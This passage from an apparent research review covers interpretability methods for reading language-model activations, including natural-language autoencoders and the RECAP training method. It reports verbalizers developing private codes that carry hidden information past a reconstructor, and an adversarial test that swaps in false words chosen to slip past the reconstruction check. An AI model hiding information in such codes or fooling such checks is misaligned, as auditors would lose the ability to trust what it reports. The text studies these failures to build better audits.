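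Displacement fits the declining scores best. The maths result is weaker evidence, because the judge accepted any plausible method in one of five descriptions, so the decline could partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. Still, choosing the version with the highest FVE would have meant choosing one that was worse at two of the tasks. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of auditing tasks.

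### Training the target to be readable

These changes and the Jacobian term proposed for transcoders leave the target network unchanged. Another approach is to train the target so that its activations become easier to read.

An early relative of this idea had nothing to do with explanations. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify images or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict n of their own hidden activations:

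loss = w₁ · classification loss + (w₂/n) · ‖â − a‖²

Here a contains the activations and â the network's predictions of them. Since both depend on the network's weights, training can reduce the error by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The networks did become simpler, with less spread in their last-layer weights and a lower estimate of how many parameters they effectively used. Accuracy usually stayed the same or fell slightly, although the smallest digit classifiers failed to learn their main task when self-prediction was emphasized too heavily. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should also be easier for others to predict, but they didn't train a companion network to test this.

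A network can become easier to predict by discarding information, which would be bad for interpretability. Dingeto found this when training pulled a small language model's activations towards a companion's reconstruction of them. The model predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes could no longer recover details that earlier probes had recovered.

Dingeto's own method, RECAP, avoids this by using facts about the text as the training target. Simple linear predictors, called heads, read an activation in the middle of the model and have to report selected content. The model trains together with them:

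loss = language-modelling loss + w · loss of the heads

Training can't make the heads accurate just by simplifying the model, because the correct answers come from the text. Dingeto then discards the heads and measures success with new probes, since training might have produced a convention shared only by the model and the original heads.

The first experiments used small models trained on template stories, so that Dingeto knew exactly what each activation could contain. With ordinary targets, the NLAs developed private codes in all five runs. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description placed her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was using them. Only 8–23% of such words affected the output of a separately trained reconstructor, compared with 53–89% for the original reconstructor.

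Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried about such codes but did not observe them in their NLAs. The stories are an extreme case, with fixed sentence patterns and a few dozen possible words. The warm start also used descriptions of complete stories, including events after the point where the activation was taken, so it trained the verbalizer to state things that the activation couldn't contain.

With RECAP, new probes read the selected content perfectly, and new NLAs described it correctly almost every time. No codes appeared in five runs. The targets' language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

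Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, which had been pretrained on ordinary text. The heads had to identify which of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. For the probes, an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects which words occurred (AUROC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by the verbalizer that had occurred | 6% | 44% |
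| Probe separates the verbalizer's true words from false ones (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The verbalizer improved greatly but was still wrong about more than half of the words it stated. A probe that found the same share of words was right about 80% of the time. Making the verbalizer larger or rewarding it directly for truth didn't make it as accurate as the probe. The probe is better at detecting content chosen in advance, and its main use with an NLA is to check what the verbalizer writes.

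Dingeto also tested this check against deliberate cheating by replacing true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing those that lowered the reconstruction score least. The least harmful replacements lowered the score only about 13% as much as random ones. With RECAP, the probe still recognised the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, but for the ordinary model it did no better than chance.

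The effect on the target's language modelling depends on how many words it has to keep readable. For 64 words, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is not distinguishable from zero. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, so the target gave the correct next token about 13–18% less probability. The first attempt with 512 words failed. The heads reached a low loss by almost always reporting "absent", and new probes found nothing extra to read. Giving rare words more weight fixed this.

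Readability fades when training continues without the heads. After 250 steps without them, the probes' AUROC had fallen from at least 0.98 to about 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to the ordinary model's. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of the gain.

Dingeto's method also requires someone to choose the content beforehand, as a probe does. RECAP gave no advantage for words that the heads had not covered. Auditors who use it therefore lose the chance of an unexpected finding, which made NLAs attractive for audits.

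The more basic objection is that RECAP changes the model it is meant to explain. It can't make a finished model readable without training it further, and what probes find in the changed copy may not be true of the model people are using. A developer can avoid this mismatch by deploying the RECAP version, but the premise that the model uses what the probes find would still be unsupported. Training with the heads rewards the target for storing the words whether or not later layers need them, and when Dingeto altered the activation at that layer, the model's behaviour barely changed.
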